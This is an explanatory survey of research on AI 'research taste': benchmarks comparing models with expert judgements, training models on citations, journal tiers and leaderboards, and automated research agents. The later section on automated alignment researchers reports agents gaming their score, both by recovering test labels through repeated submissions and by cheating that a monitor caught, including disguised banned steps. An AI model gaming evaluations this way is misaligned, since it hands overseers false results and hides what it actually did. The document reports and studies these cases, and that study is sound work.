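Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Often nobody in the other discussion pair had scored both proposals, so Baig's team drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had read it and compared the two scores. On the 50 proposal pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

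The best of the 19 models tested, Fable 5, scored 60%. Kimi K3 scored 59% and Grok 4.5 scored 58%, while some of the strongest models on other benchmarks scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but not the other models. Only some models improved when shown earlier judgements by the same researchers. The models' explanations often relied on crude cues, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

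One of the models' biases came from the order of the two proposals. For the worst-affected model, swapping them changed the probability it gave each one by an average of 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes any bias towards the proposal that comes first, but models whose answers changed more with the order still tended to score lower.

Models also judged proposals by how well they answered the original question. The researchers' instructions, which the models could also read, said to ignore this because every proposal answered its question well enough. The bias did the most harm when both proposals answered the same question.

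| Model | All pairs | Different questions, question shown | Same question, question shown | Same question, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |

Hiding the question raised these five models' scores on the same-question pairs by 17 points on average. There are only 18 such pairs, so this is a gain of about three pairs per model. When the models could see the question, they scored well below chance, so they tended to choose the proposal the researcher liked less. This may be because the models reward direct answers, and so rate highly the kind of proposal that one researcher complained about, which merely carried out the question.

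Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, close to the researchers' estimated 76%. Much of its overall shortfall therefore comes from the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, where a different prompt might remove some of the bias.

Unlike the researchers, the models also gave little weight to novelty, although they could recognise it. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was newer, the answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own. The models mostly preferred whichever proposal they judged more important, and their judgements of importance had little relation to the researchers' choices.

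### What 92 pairs can show

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. A model that guessed would score 60% or more about 4% of the time. If all 19 models guessed independently, at least one would score as high as Fable 5 about half the time. This estimate is rough because the models' answers aren't independent, but it means the ranking is very weak evidence of which models have better judgement.

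The evidence for a gap between the researchers and the best model is stronger. If every pair counted as a separate observation, the 17-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points. But some pairs share proposals, and four proposals appear ten times each. Without the pairs that contain those four, the researchers' estimate falls to 70% and Fable 5's score rises to 62%. With only 52 pairs left, an 8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

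The 77% estimate also depends on which pairs Baig and colleagues dropped when they limited each proposal to ten pairs. When they dropped pairs at random instead, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, and three supplied 79. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' comparisons went against the benchmark's answer, so a model could lose marks there for agreeing with the majority.

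Readers raised further objections when Baig and colleagues presented the benchmark on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that the researchers' agreement beat chance only after they had discussed their judgements, which the models couldn't do. One of the developers conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion, and noted that Fable 5 had used little computation and had no web search.

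Judgements made this quickly can miss a lot. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, in the first selection round for the Fellows Program. None of the selectors noticed that a model had written them. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. Baig and colleagues attribute the better result partly to the limits of quick review and partly to models' ability to write good proposals.

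### Using citations as the verdict

*TastyBench* tests models' taste against citations instead of expert opinions. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by citation velocity, the rate at which each paper gained citations over its first 15 months. A paper that other researchers cite quickly has probably helped them, so a model with good taste might be able to pick it out from a description of the method. One model reduced each abstract to its core idea, without results, and other models chose which of two ideas to pursue. *TastyBench* turned these choices into a ranking and compared it with the ranking by citations.

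Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly. They did no better when prompted to consider only citation speed, so the problem wasn't simply that they were judging by something other than popularity. Longer descriptions of the methods didn't help much either.

The developers list several reasons to distrust their measure. Citation speed may reflect famous authors or access to compute more than the quality of the idea. The set contained only published papers with at least 20 citations, so the test couldn't show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail. No people took the test, and human researchers might have done just as badly. The developers therefore concluded only that the models didn't have superhuman taste, not that they were worse than people. The same doubts apply to training a model on citation counts.

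A reader of *TastyBench* suggested a different test, in which a model learns the state of a field up to some date, proposes research topics, and is scored on how well those topics match what researchers in the field did next. The developers replied that what researchers actually did may not be the best guide to what they should have done.

### Proposals compared with a field's next papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with papers that people published between January and August 2026. The proposals and papers covered four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The agents used six different language models and could search only papers published up to the end of 2025.

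They measured how closely the proposals matched the new papers in the earlier work they cited and the ideas they contained. To compare ideas, they had a model summarise each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether two documents matched under each heading, and rare matches, such as a shared approach, counted for more.

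New papers by people also differ greatly from one another. When Zhong and colleagues compared each 2026 paper with the other 2026 papers, the average idea score was about 12%, which they treat as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas, so their raw idea score was about 2%. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals raised that score only slightly.

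The comparison with the human level favors people. Researchers publishing in mid-2026 could all respond to models and methods released that spring, whereas the agents' library stopped in December 2025. A fairer comparison would have people write proposals from the 2025 literature alone. But the missing news probably isn't the main reason the agents scored lower. Four of the six models may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training, yet they matched fewer human ideas than the two older models, reaching 14% of the human level compared with 26%.

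Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents can find the directions a field is working on but rarely arrive at the same approach as human researchers. In one of their examples, a model is divided into many specialist parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. Loading experts from slow memory takes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the model to reuse experts it had already loaded. One agent identified the same problem but left the model unchanged and proposed software to predict which experts the model would need.

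If this holds generally, the models' weakness is closer to tactical than to strategic taste, the opposite of what most forecasts assume. The detailed figures support this only partly. In machine-learning systems, 28% of human papers shared a specific problem with another human paper, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals covered the problems of only 1% to 2% of human papers. The agents did well on directions only when Zhong and colleagues defined them by broad labels for task and method. Even then, in a check of one model in automated research, the best group of agents reached only about half of the combinations of task and method that people worked on.

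### Choosing a project's next direction

In *IdeaTaste*, agents had to produce their own ideas. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models the simpler task of choosing between two research directions. Each question described a real project's goal and results so far, followed by one direction that the project's authors had suggested as future work and one from a similar paper. Eight models answered 80 such questions, based on 19 recent papers, with each pair of directions shown in both orders.

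The models chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45% to 67.5% of the pairs, and the alternative in both orders for 15% to 36%. For the rest, their answer changed with the order. In a small pilot, ten people judged 23 of the pairs, seeing each in only one order, and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time.

Trehan and Chopra don't compare the two sets of figures directly, because a model had to choose the authors' direction twice to count as agreeing. A rough conversion is to add half of the cases where a model changed its answer, since it chose the authors' direction one time out of two. This gives about 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model that agreed most, and between 54% and 59% for the model that agreed least. On this measure, models agree with authors about as often as other people do, or more often. But high agreement here doesn't require much taste, because the authors' direction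 was closer in wording to the project description in 80% of the pairs. A program that compared wording would have agreed with the authors more often than any model did.

The disagreements are more informative. When Trehan and Chopra reworded the prompt in several ways, the models mostly kept the choices that differed from the authors'. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the alternative to the authors' direction. They often chose to test whether a method would scale or generalise rather than apply it. For example, one project found a more efficient way to adapt models, and its authors suggested building it into existing software. GPT-5.2 Pro called that engineering and chose to test whether the method generalised. Trehan and Chopra accept that the alternatives could be the better directions, so they describe their results as alignment with authors rather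 than accuracy. A future-work section is also a weak record of a choice, because authors don't have to do what they list there.

### Agreement and conformity

The main objection to all these tests is that they reward a model for thinking like today's researchers. Good research often starts from an idea that most of the field has passed over, so a model with better taste than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

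*IdeaTaste* contains evidence for this. Zhong and colleagues also had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 of the proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The models whose ideas most often matched the field's papers received the lowest ratings.

| Source of the ideas | Idea score against 2026 papers | Reviewers' overall rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 23 |
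| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 47 |
| Human papers from 2026 | 12.3% | 49 |

The idea scores are averages over the four areas for agents that had an assigned topic and could see one another's proposals. The reviewers read only 16 proposals from each model, and vague ideas may match other people's work more easily than specific ones. Still, the model with the highest idea score wrote the proposals the reviewers liked least.

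Zhong and colleagues reply by comparing AI proposals that had a counterpart among the human papers with those that did not. Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were less likely to succeed, at 47 points against 54, which suggests that these ideas were weaker and not merely overlooked. But the overall ratings of the two groups were almost the same, at 38 and 39. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, and may have marked some down because of it. And since the reviewers belong to the same community, their doubts about an unusual idea could be another form of conformity.

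A better reply to the objection is that superior taste would lower a model's score only if researchers tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, a better judge agrees with them more often. By the formula above, the 77% agreement in *TASTE* would then mean that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge would score about 87%, well above the researchers. But suppose that they all lean the wrong way on a fifth of the pairs. A perfect judge would then score about 72%, slightly below the researchers, and *TASTE* couldn't distinguish it from a judge with slightly worse taste than theirs.

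Today's models score near 50%, and their choices can change when the order of two proposals is swapped or when they are shown the question the proposals answer. This suggests weak or misdirected judgement rather than unusually good taste. A researcher with unusually good taste would disagree with colleagues consistently, and neither change would affect her choice.

Some of the models' disagreements with human researchers are consistent, as Trehan and Chopra found, and many models share them. These shared preferences could come from insight or from habit. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models and domain experts chose which papers to cite from identical sets on a single topic. Models from different companies shared a pattern of preferences that didn't appear among the experts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) similarly reports that models' ideas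 cluster around a few types of opportunity, while human papers are more varied. Neither result proves that the models' preferences are bad, but a lab that used several models from different companies to make its choices might get less variety than it expected.

The conformity objection will become more serious as models improve, because a benchmark of expert agreement can show that a model is far below experts but not how far it has surpassed them. *TasteVal* avoids this limit by having developers score results, and the best model it tested already matched experts' scores with less than half the compute. However, its tasks give quick, measurable feedback, while *TASTE* covers proposals that are hard to check.

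When a model and experts consistently disagree about which of two projects is better, someone has to carry out both to find out who is right. A project in the Fellows Program takes two people four months, so settling 20 disagreements would take 40 projects and about 27 years of human labour. Capable agents could do much of that work, but people would still have to judge which result in each pair mattered more.

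## Training a model to have research taste

Most models in the benchmarks above had no special training in judging research, so their scores are little evidence of whether such training would work. Forecasters expect AI to acquire taste late largely because grading research ideas takes so much time and work. Several groups have therefore used existing records as grades, such as citation counts, journal rankings and benchmark results. If models can learn taste from these records, the main argument that AI will acquire it last becomes much weaker.

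### Learning what a field rewards

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict citations. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and kept a pair only if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics. During training, a model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, as in training on maths problems with known answers.

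Training raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counted only if the model picked the right paper whichever of the two came first, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. In computer science, which includes AI, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% and the trained model scored 83.5%.

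These scores are far better than those on *TastyBench*, where models could hardly predict which papers would gain citations fastest. One likely reason is that *TastyBench* removed the results from each abstract, while Tong and colleagues used whole abstracts. An abstract usually reports how well a method worked, which a researcher choosing a project can't know. Tong and colleagues' test pairs were also fairly easy, because one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more.

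Citations depend on fame and fashion as well as merit. To limit the effect of fame, Tong and colleagues tested the models on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist, and training still improved accuracy by at least 8 points. The effect of fashion is harder to remove. A paper on a popular topic gets cited partly because many people work on that topic, and a model can learn which topics are popular. A lab that followed such a model's advice would tend to join crowded areas, where one more project may add little.

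Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to build up and that reviewers can't see them when judging an idea. They instead sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers, then reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theory but no methods, results or names. Models learned to identify a pitch's tier from about 2,100 to 5,600 examples per field.

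The best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology), compared with 25% for guessing. Averaged over the eight fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 30.9%. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who were right 36.2% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tie, though each pitch had only about three votes. The best trained model, which has only 4 billion parameters, scored 59.2% on all 120 pitches.

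Much of that lead probably comes from learning where the lines between tiers fall. Models that hadn't been fine-tuned rated pitches too highly, and six of 11 never put a management pitch in the lowest tier. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the four-tier test from about chance to 55.0%. When Gong and colleagues asked it which of two pitches came from the higher tier, its accuracy rose from 76.0% before fine-tuning to 84.3% after. GPT-4.1 could already rank pitches fairly well, so the 8-point gain is a better measure of how much taste it learned than the gain on the four-tier test.

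Journals also reward convention, and Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant theories. They also count every article in a top journal as exceptional, including the weak ones. The pitches come from finished articles that reviewers and editors have often helped to shape, so a model may partly be recognising the polish of a top journal. When the pitches were cut to brief statements of the idea, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1 nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model evidently relied on details that a researcher with a rough idea might not have written yet.

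### Learning which method scores higher

Experimental results are closer to what an AI lab wants to know. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected such results from leaderboards, public tables that rank methods by their benchmark scores. They formed 11,488 pairs of ideas, mostly for language tasks, and removed results and model names from the descriptions. The model reads what the benchmark measures and predicts which idea scored higher. Wen and colleagues combined the results from several benchmarks into one verdict, but here an idea can win on one benchmark and lose on another.

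Training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 20.1% to 77.1% on 869 test pairs, counting only pairs it judged correctly in both orders. GPT-5 scored 61.1% at its highest reasoning setting, without training on the task.

Some of the gain comes from recognising which idea is newer. The newer idea won in 57% of the training pairs and the older one in 18%, and in the rest both ideas were from the same year. On the test pairs, the trained model was right 85% of the time when the newer idea had won and 70% when the older one had. A rule that picked the newer idea, and chose at random when the years matched, would have scored about 67%, which is also better than GPT-5. The model doesn't see the dates, but the techniques in a description often show how old the idea is.

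This rule doesn't help a researcher choose between two new ideas. The closest match in the data is pairs from the same year, and the trained model was right on 65% of them. That is well above chance, so the model has learned something besides the age of ideas.

Leaderboards also favour ideas that raise a score slightly over ideas that change what people can do. In the sparse-attention example, a pattern that makes long texts practical to process but loses a little accuracy would rank below ordinary attention on a leaderboard that measures only accuracy. A method may also win because its developers had a larger model or more compute, and the idea is then labelled as the reason for the win.

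Making the models explain their choices didn't improve their accuracy. The models that Mule and colleagues trained to reason before answering were 71.4% accurate, compared with 77.1% for the one that only named the winner. In management, a reasoning model scored 40.3%, well below the models that Gong and colleagues trained directly on the tiers. When Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning without first showing the model examples of good reasoning, it stopped reasoning and produced just enough text to get the reward, but it was still 72.7% accurate. A lab could use such a model to filter ideas, but its staff couldn't check the reasons for a surprising recommendation.

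### Learning one researcher's preferences

A lab could also try to copy the taste of its best researchers. Baig and colleagues' benchmark suggests that experienced people often disagree, so averaging their ratings may lose something valuable. But one person can rate only a limited number of ideas.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, worked with seven researchers in quantum algorithms, each of whom chose between 15 pairs of proposals. The underlying model, GPT-5.5, stayed unchanged. It scored every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and a formula turned the scores into a preference:

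preference for A over B = Σ *w*ₖ(*s*ₖ(A) − *s*ₖ(B)) + adjustments from rules

Here *s*ₖ is a proposal's score on criterion *k*, and *w*ₖ is how much the researcher cares about that criterion. Suppose A scores 4 on novelty and 2 on generality, and B scores 2 and 4. A researcher who weights novelty at 0.6 and generality at 0.4 prefers A by 0.4, and one with the opposite weights prefers B by 0.4. The rules cover preferences that depend on context, which fixed weights can't express.

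Fifteen choices are too few to fit all this from scratch, so the method starts from weights and rules for researchers in general. To build them, a second model reviewed the mistakes and evidence that emerged after each proposal, such as later papers and citations, then edited the scoring instructions and rules. For example, if a proposal turned out to be less novel than it claimed, the model could require stronger evidence for a high novelty score. A filter rejected edits that revealed the outcome, and the remaining edits were kept only if they improved predictions on other proposals. When the finished system judges a new proposal, it sees only what was known when the proposal was written.

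On ten further pairs per researcher, the system scored 0.693. A perfect score is 1, and choices the researcher felt sure about count for more. GPT-5.5 scored 0.479 with the 15 choices in its prompt. The general starting point alone scored 0.680, so the researchers' own choices added 0.013. The general preferences came from a panel of language models that had seen the later evidence, so it is unclear how closely they match what good scientists would choose.

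*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used much more data on each person. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-written ideas, and a separate model learned from each researcher's ratings. Given two ideas, the models correctly predicted which one their own researcher preferred 77% and 80% of the time, and which one the other researcher preferred 75% of the time. Models that learned from ratings by other language models were right 46% to 67% of the time. Most of what the researchers' models learned was therefore taste that the two people shared, although two people are too few to show how common this is.

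### From judging ideas to proposing them

A model that can grade ideas can also train another model to produce them. Tong and colleagues gave a second model a highly cited paper and had it write several follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The citation judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. After this training, a panel of three other language models preferred the second model's new ideas to its earlier ones 81.5% of the time.

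Nearly three-quarters of the improvement over an even split didn't depend on learning from citations, since the panel still preferred the new ideas 73.0% of the time when an untrained model served as the judge. The panel judged which idea would get more citations, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. The result shows that one model can learn to write abstracts that other models expect people to cite, but it doesn't show whether the projects would work, which a lab needs to know.

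An idea generator may learn to propose whatever its judge overrates, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment. It can easily do this, for example by polishing its descriptions, repackaging known work or claiming results it doesn't have. Gu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having one model rewrite each idea in neutral language before the judge scores it, and another deduct points for unsupported claims, unoriginal ideas and impractical plans.

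Their two PhD researchers compared the resulting ideas with those of GPT-4.1, an older general model. One preferred the new ideas in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17. That is 36 of 60 in total, and coin flips would do at least as well about 8% of the time. The result is weak, but the judges were the people whose taste the system was supposed to copy. Tong and colleagues did not test their ideas this way.

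### New fields and new directions

A model that learned to judge research from past papers should also work on research that differs from them. All three large training studies tested their models outside the field they had trained on, and guessing would score about 25% in every case.

| Training data | Same field | Other fields | Comparison in the other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, computer science only | 82.7% | 70.9% (physics) | 64.4% (same model before training) |
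| Journals, management only | 55.0% | 37.9% (seven social sciences) | About 32% (two frontier models) |
| Leaderboards, language tasks | 77.1% | 45.7% (speech, molecules and others) | 46.0% (GPT-5) |

Some skill carries over in the first two cases, but most is specific to the field. The citation judge gained 17 points on physics when its training data included physics papers and 6 points when it didn't. The 8-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-5 by 16 points on language tasks only matched it elsewhere, though a version trained with reinforcement learning reached 49.1%. That version scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs, which also come from AI papers, well above GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning.

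A model's taste also has to hold up on work written after its training data ends. The citation judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, the year after its training data ended, which is as well as it did on older papers. Journal standards seem to change faster. A management model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, while a model trained on recent data scored 58.3%. The first model also rated far too many pitches exceptional. Gong and colleagues think journal standards have risen since then, though the older training set was also about a quarter smaller.

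Neither test is a good measure of how well a judge rates new directions, because most papers in any year extend the previous year's work. A judge can score well by assuming that the field's preferences will last, and the few papers that change those preferences barely affect the average. Suppose somebody had trained a judge on machine-translation papers up to 2016. It would have seen many systems improve by refining recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, and would have had little reason to favour the 2017 Transformer proposal, which dropped recurrence and relied on attention alone. A better test would compare the judge's ratings of papers that started new lines of work with its ratings of ordinary papers from the same month.

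### What a lab's own records could add

These academic groups worked with published papers, public leaderboards and ratings from a few people. A frontier lab also has logs of its own experiments, including the ones that failed. There are no published results from training on such logs, so any estimate of what a lab could achieve with them is an inference.

Failed experiments are probably the most valuable part of the training data. Suppose a lab tries 1,000 ideas and 50 work, and 40 of those 50 add a new component to the model. If people publish only the successes, adding a component looks like a good sign, because 80% of successful ideas do it. But if 760 of the 950 failures also added one, that is 80% too, and adding a component doesn't help predict whether an idea will work. A model can learn from public records which of two successes was bigger, but the lab mostly needs to know which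 ideas will fail.

Logs would also show how each idea performed at several scales, so a model could learn which small-scale gains tend to disappear in larger runs. They would be more recent than published papers, and they would come from the lab's own setting, which made a large difference in Wang and colleagues' tests.

A lab may produce enough data to train a model in tactical taste. If 100 teams each logged one small training run a week, the lab would have about 5,000 results a year, similar to the larger training sets that Gong and colleagues used. Each result could also be compared with many others.

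Logs would have their own biases, though. They cover only experiments that the staff thought worth running, so a model trained on them could learn the lab's habits, just as one trained on journals learns a field's conventions. Some failures also come from bugs. If a bug led the researcher in the sparse-attention example to give up on a pattern, the log would record a good idea as a bad one. A lab could correct for this by regularly running some ideas that the model rates poorly, but that would take compute from ideas its researchers believe in.

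Strategic taste would be much harder to train this way, because whole projects produce far fewer results. If those 100 teams each finished two projects a year, the lab would need more than ten years to collect as many results as the smallest journal training set. By then, most of the results would concern models the lab no longer used. Agents could finish projects faster, but the lab would still have to wait to find out which projects had mattered.

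## Giving AI agents an open research question

In most of the tests described so far, a model judged ideas that people had already written down. A more demanding test gives AI agents a research problem and lets them choose hypotheses, run experiments and draw conclusions. The difficulty depends on how much people decide beforehand. In the sparse-attention example, a lab could ask its agents to raise a score, such as accuracy on long documents with a fixed amount of compute. It could instead ask them only how to make processing long texts practical, or give them a recent paper on attention and ask what to test next.

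### When people supply the score

Agents have done best on problems that can be scored automatically. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a team of agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of this work, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. They scored each method as follows:

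performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of a student trained on the correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that gets the student to 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could share findings and code, then recovered 97% in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

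The comparison favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent a total of 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring server. The 97% is therefore the best result of a long search on one test, and some of it may come from luck or quirks of the data.

The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on code, and even the code result was twice the human one. Another method recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse on code. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had recovered 78% of the original gap. The failure is a reason for caution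 about small-scale results, though it doesn't show how the method that recovered 97% would do in production.

People also made some of the research choices by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Agents without these directions soon converged on a few ideas and recovered a little under 70%. Giving the agents a fixed sequence of steps made their results worse, and so did giving them a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work.

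Some agents gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Agents also worked out the correct labels for individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. Each test took about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

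The score was the geometric mean of a method's gains on three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and made no progress on a third would score zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. They kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method improved on it for all ten kinds of misbehaviour.

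Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea for comparison. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But the humans couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The comparison shows that a long search with feedback beats a single guess, and Chen and colleagues also don't treat it as a direct contest.

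A more informative test of human direction compared 30 agent runs that each started from one human idea with 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which starting directions helped a great deal. The later agents used a newer model and began with a shared literature review, either of which might have made human hints unnecessary. They could also abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try. When agents can test a new method every half hour, a good starting point soon stops mattering, so the result is weak evidence about projects that allow only one or two attempts.

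Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Others involved training data that imitated a benchmark, or a disguised version of a banned step. Only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its problem. The count includes only cases that a monitoring model caught, so the true number may be higher.

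In an early trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, which covered only the same ten problems.

### When people supply only the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to optimize. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't remember the answers or look them up.

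One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model has shifted away from what the model can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and credits for renting chips.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to work around a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

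The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. In the personas paper, the agent had used a few hand-picked traits and small training sets without justifying either, and the reviewer thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. In the tables paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The reviewers also found both papers very hard to read.

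Both reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested them poorly. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. Both relied on small or artificial datasets that could easily miss a real effect, and an experiment with a 30% chance of detecting a real effect will reject about seven in ten good ideas.

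The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither looked for a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than at doing it. They can't confirm this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

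When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, most of the failures recurred. This agent did find a dataset with a real shift, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on comparing hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one at scale.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, and they published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation. The scores were so low that a more sympathetic reviewer would probably still have rejected both papers.

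### When agents choose their own directions

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave six agents a broad question and let each choose what to investigate within it. The agents worked in a simulated research community called Station, where they could run experiments and publish papers for one another. Three of the questions came from papers presented at another leading conference, ICLR. Du and Chung withheld the findings, turned off web access, and counted how many of each paper's 10 to 12 findings appeared in the agents' reports with supporting evidence.

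| Question | What the agents received | Findings recovered by Station | Findings recovered by other agent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a program that learned a box-pushing game by trial and error plan ahead? | The trained program | 76% | 6% to 19% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | The trained model | 70% | 32% to 37% |
| How do recurrent networks store information over time? | A memory task and tools for training networks | 42% | 0% to 11% |

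On average, Station recovered 63% of the findings, while the other systems recovered 14% to 21% with the same amount of experiment time. Much of the difference seems to come from how the agents were organised, because the other systems used the same or similar models. In Station, a supervising agent made each of the others pursue its chosen direction for a minimum period. The agents also periodically had to consider whether human researchers would find their work interesting. Without these two measures, Station's score on the game question fell from 76% to 58%.

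The papers were public, so some of their findings may have been in the models' training data. The other systems' poor results suggest that remembering the findings wasn't enough, though it may have helped a group that kept working on one question for longer. Chung also co-wrote the paper on the game, and Station did best on that question.

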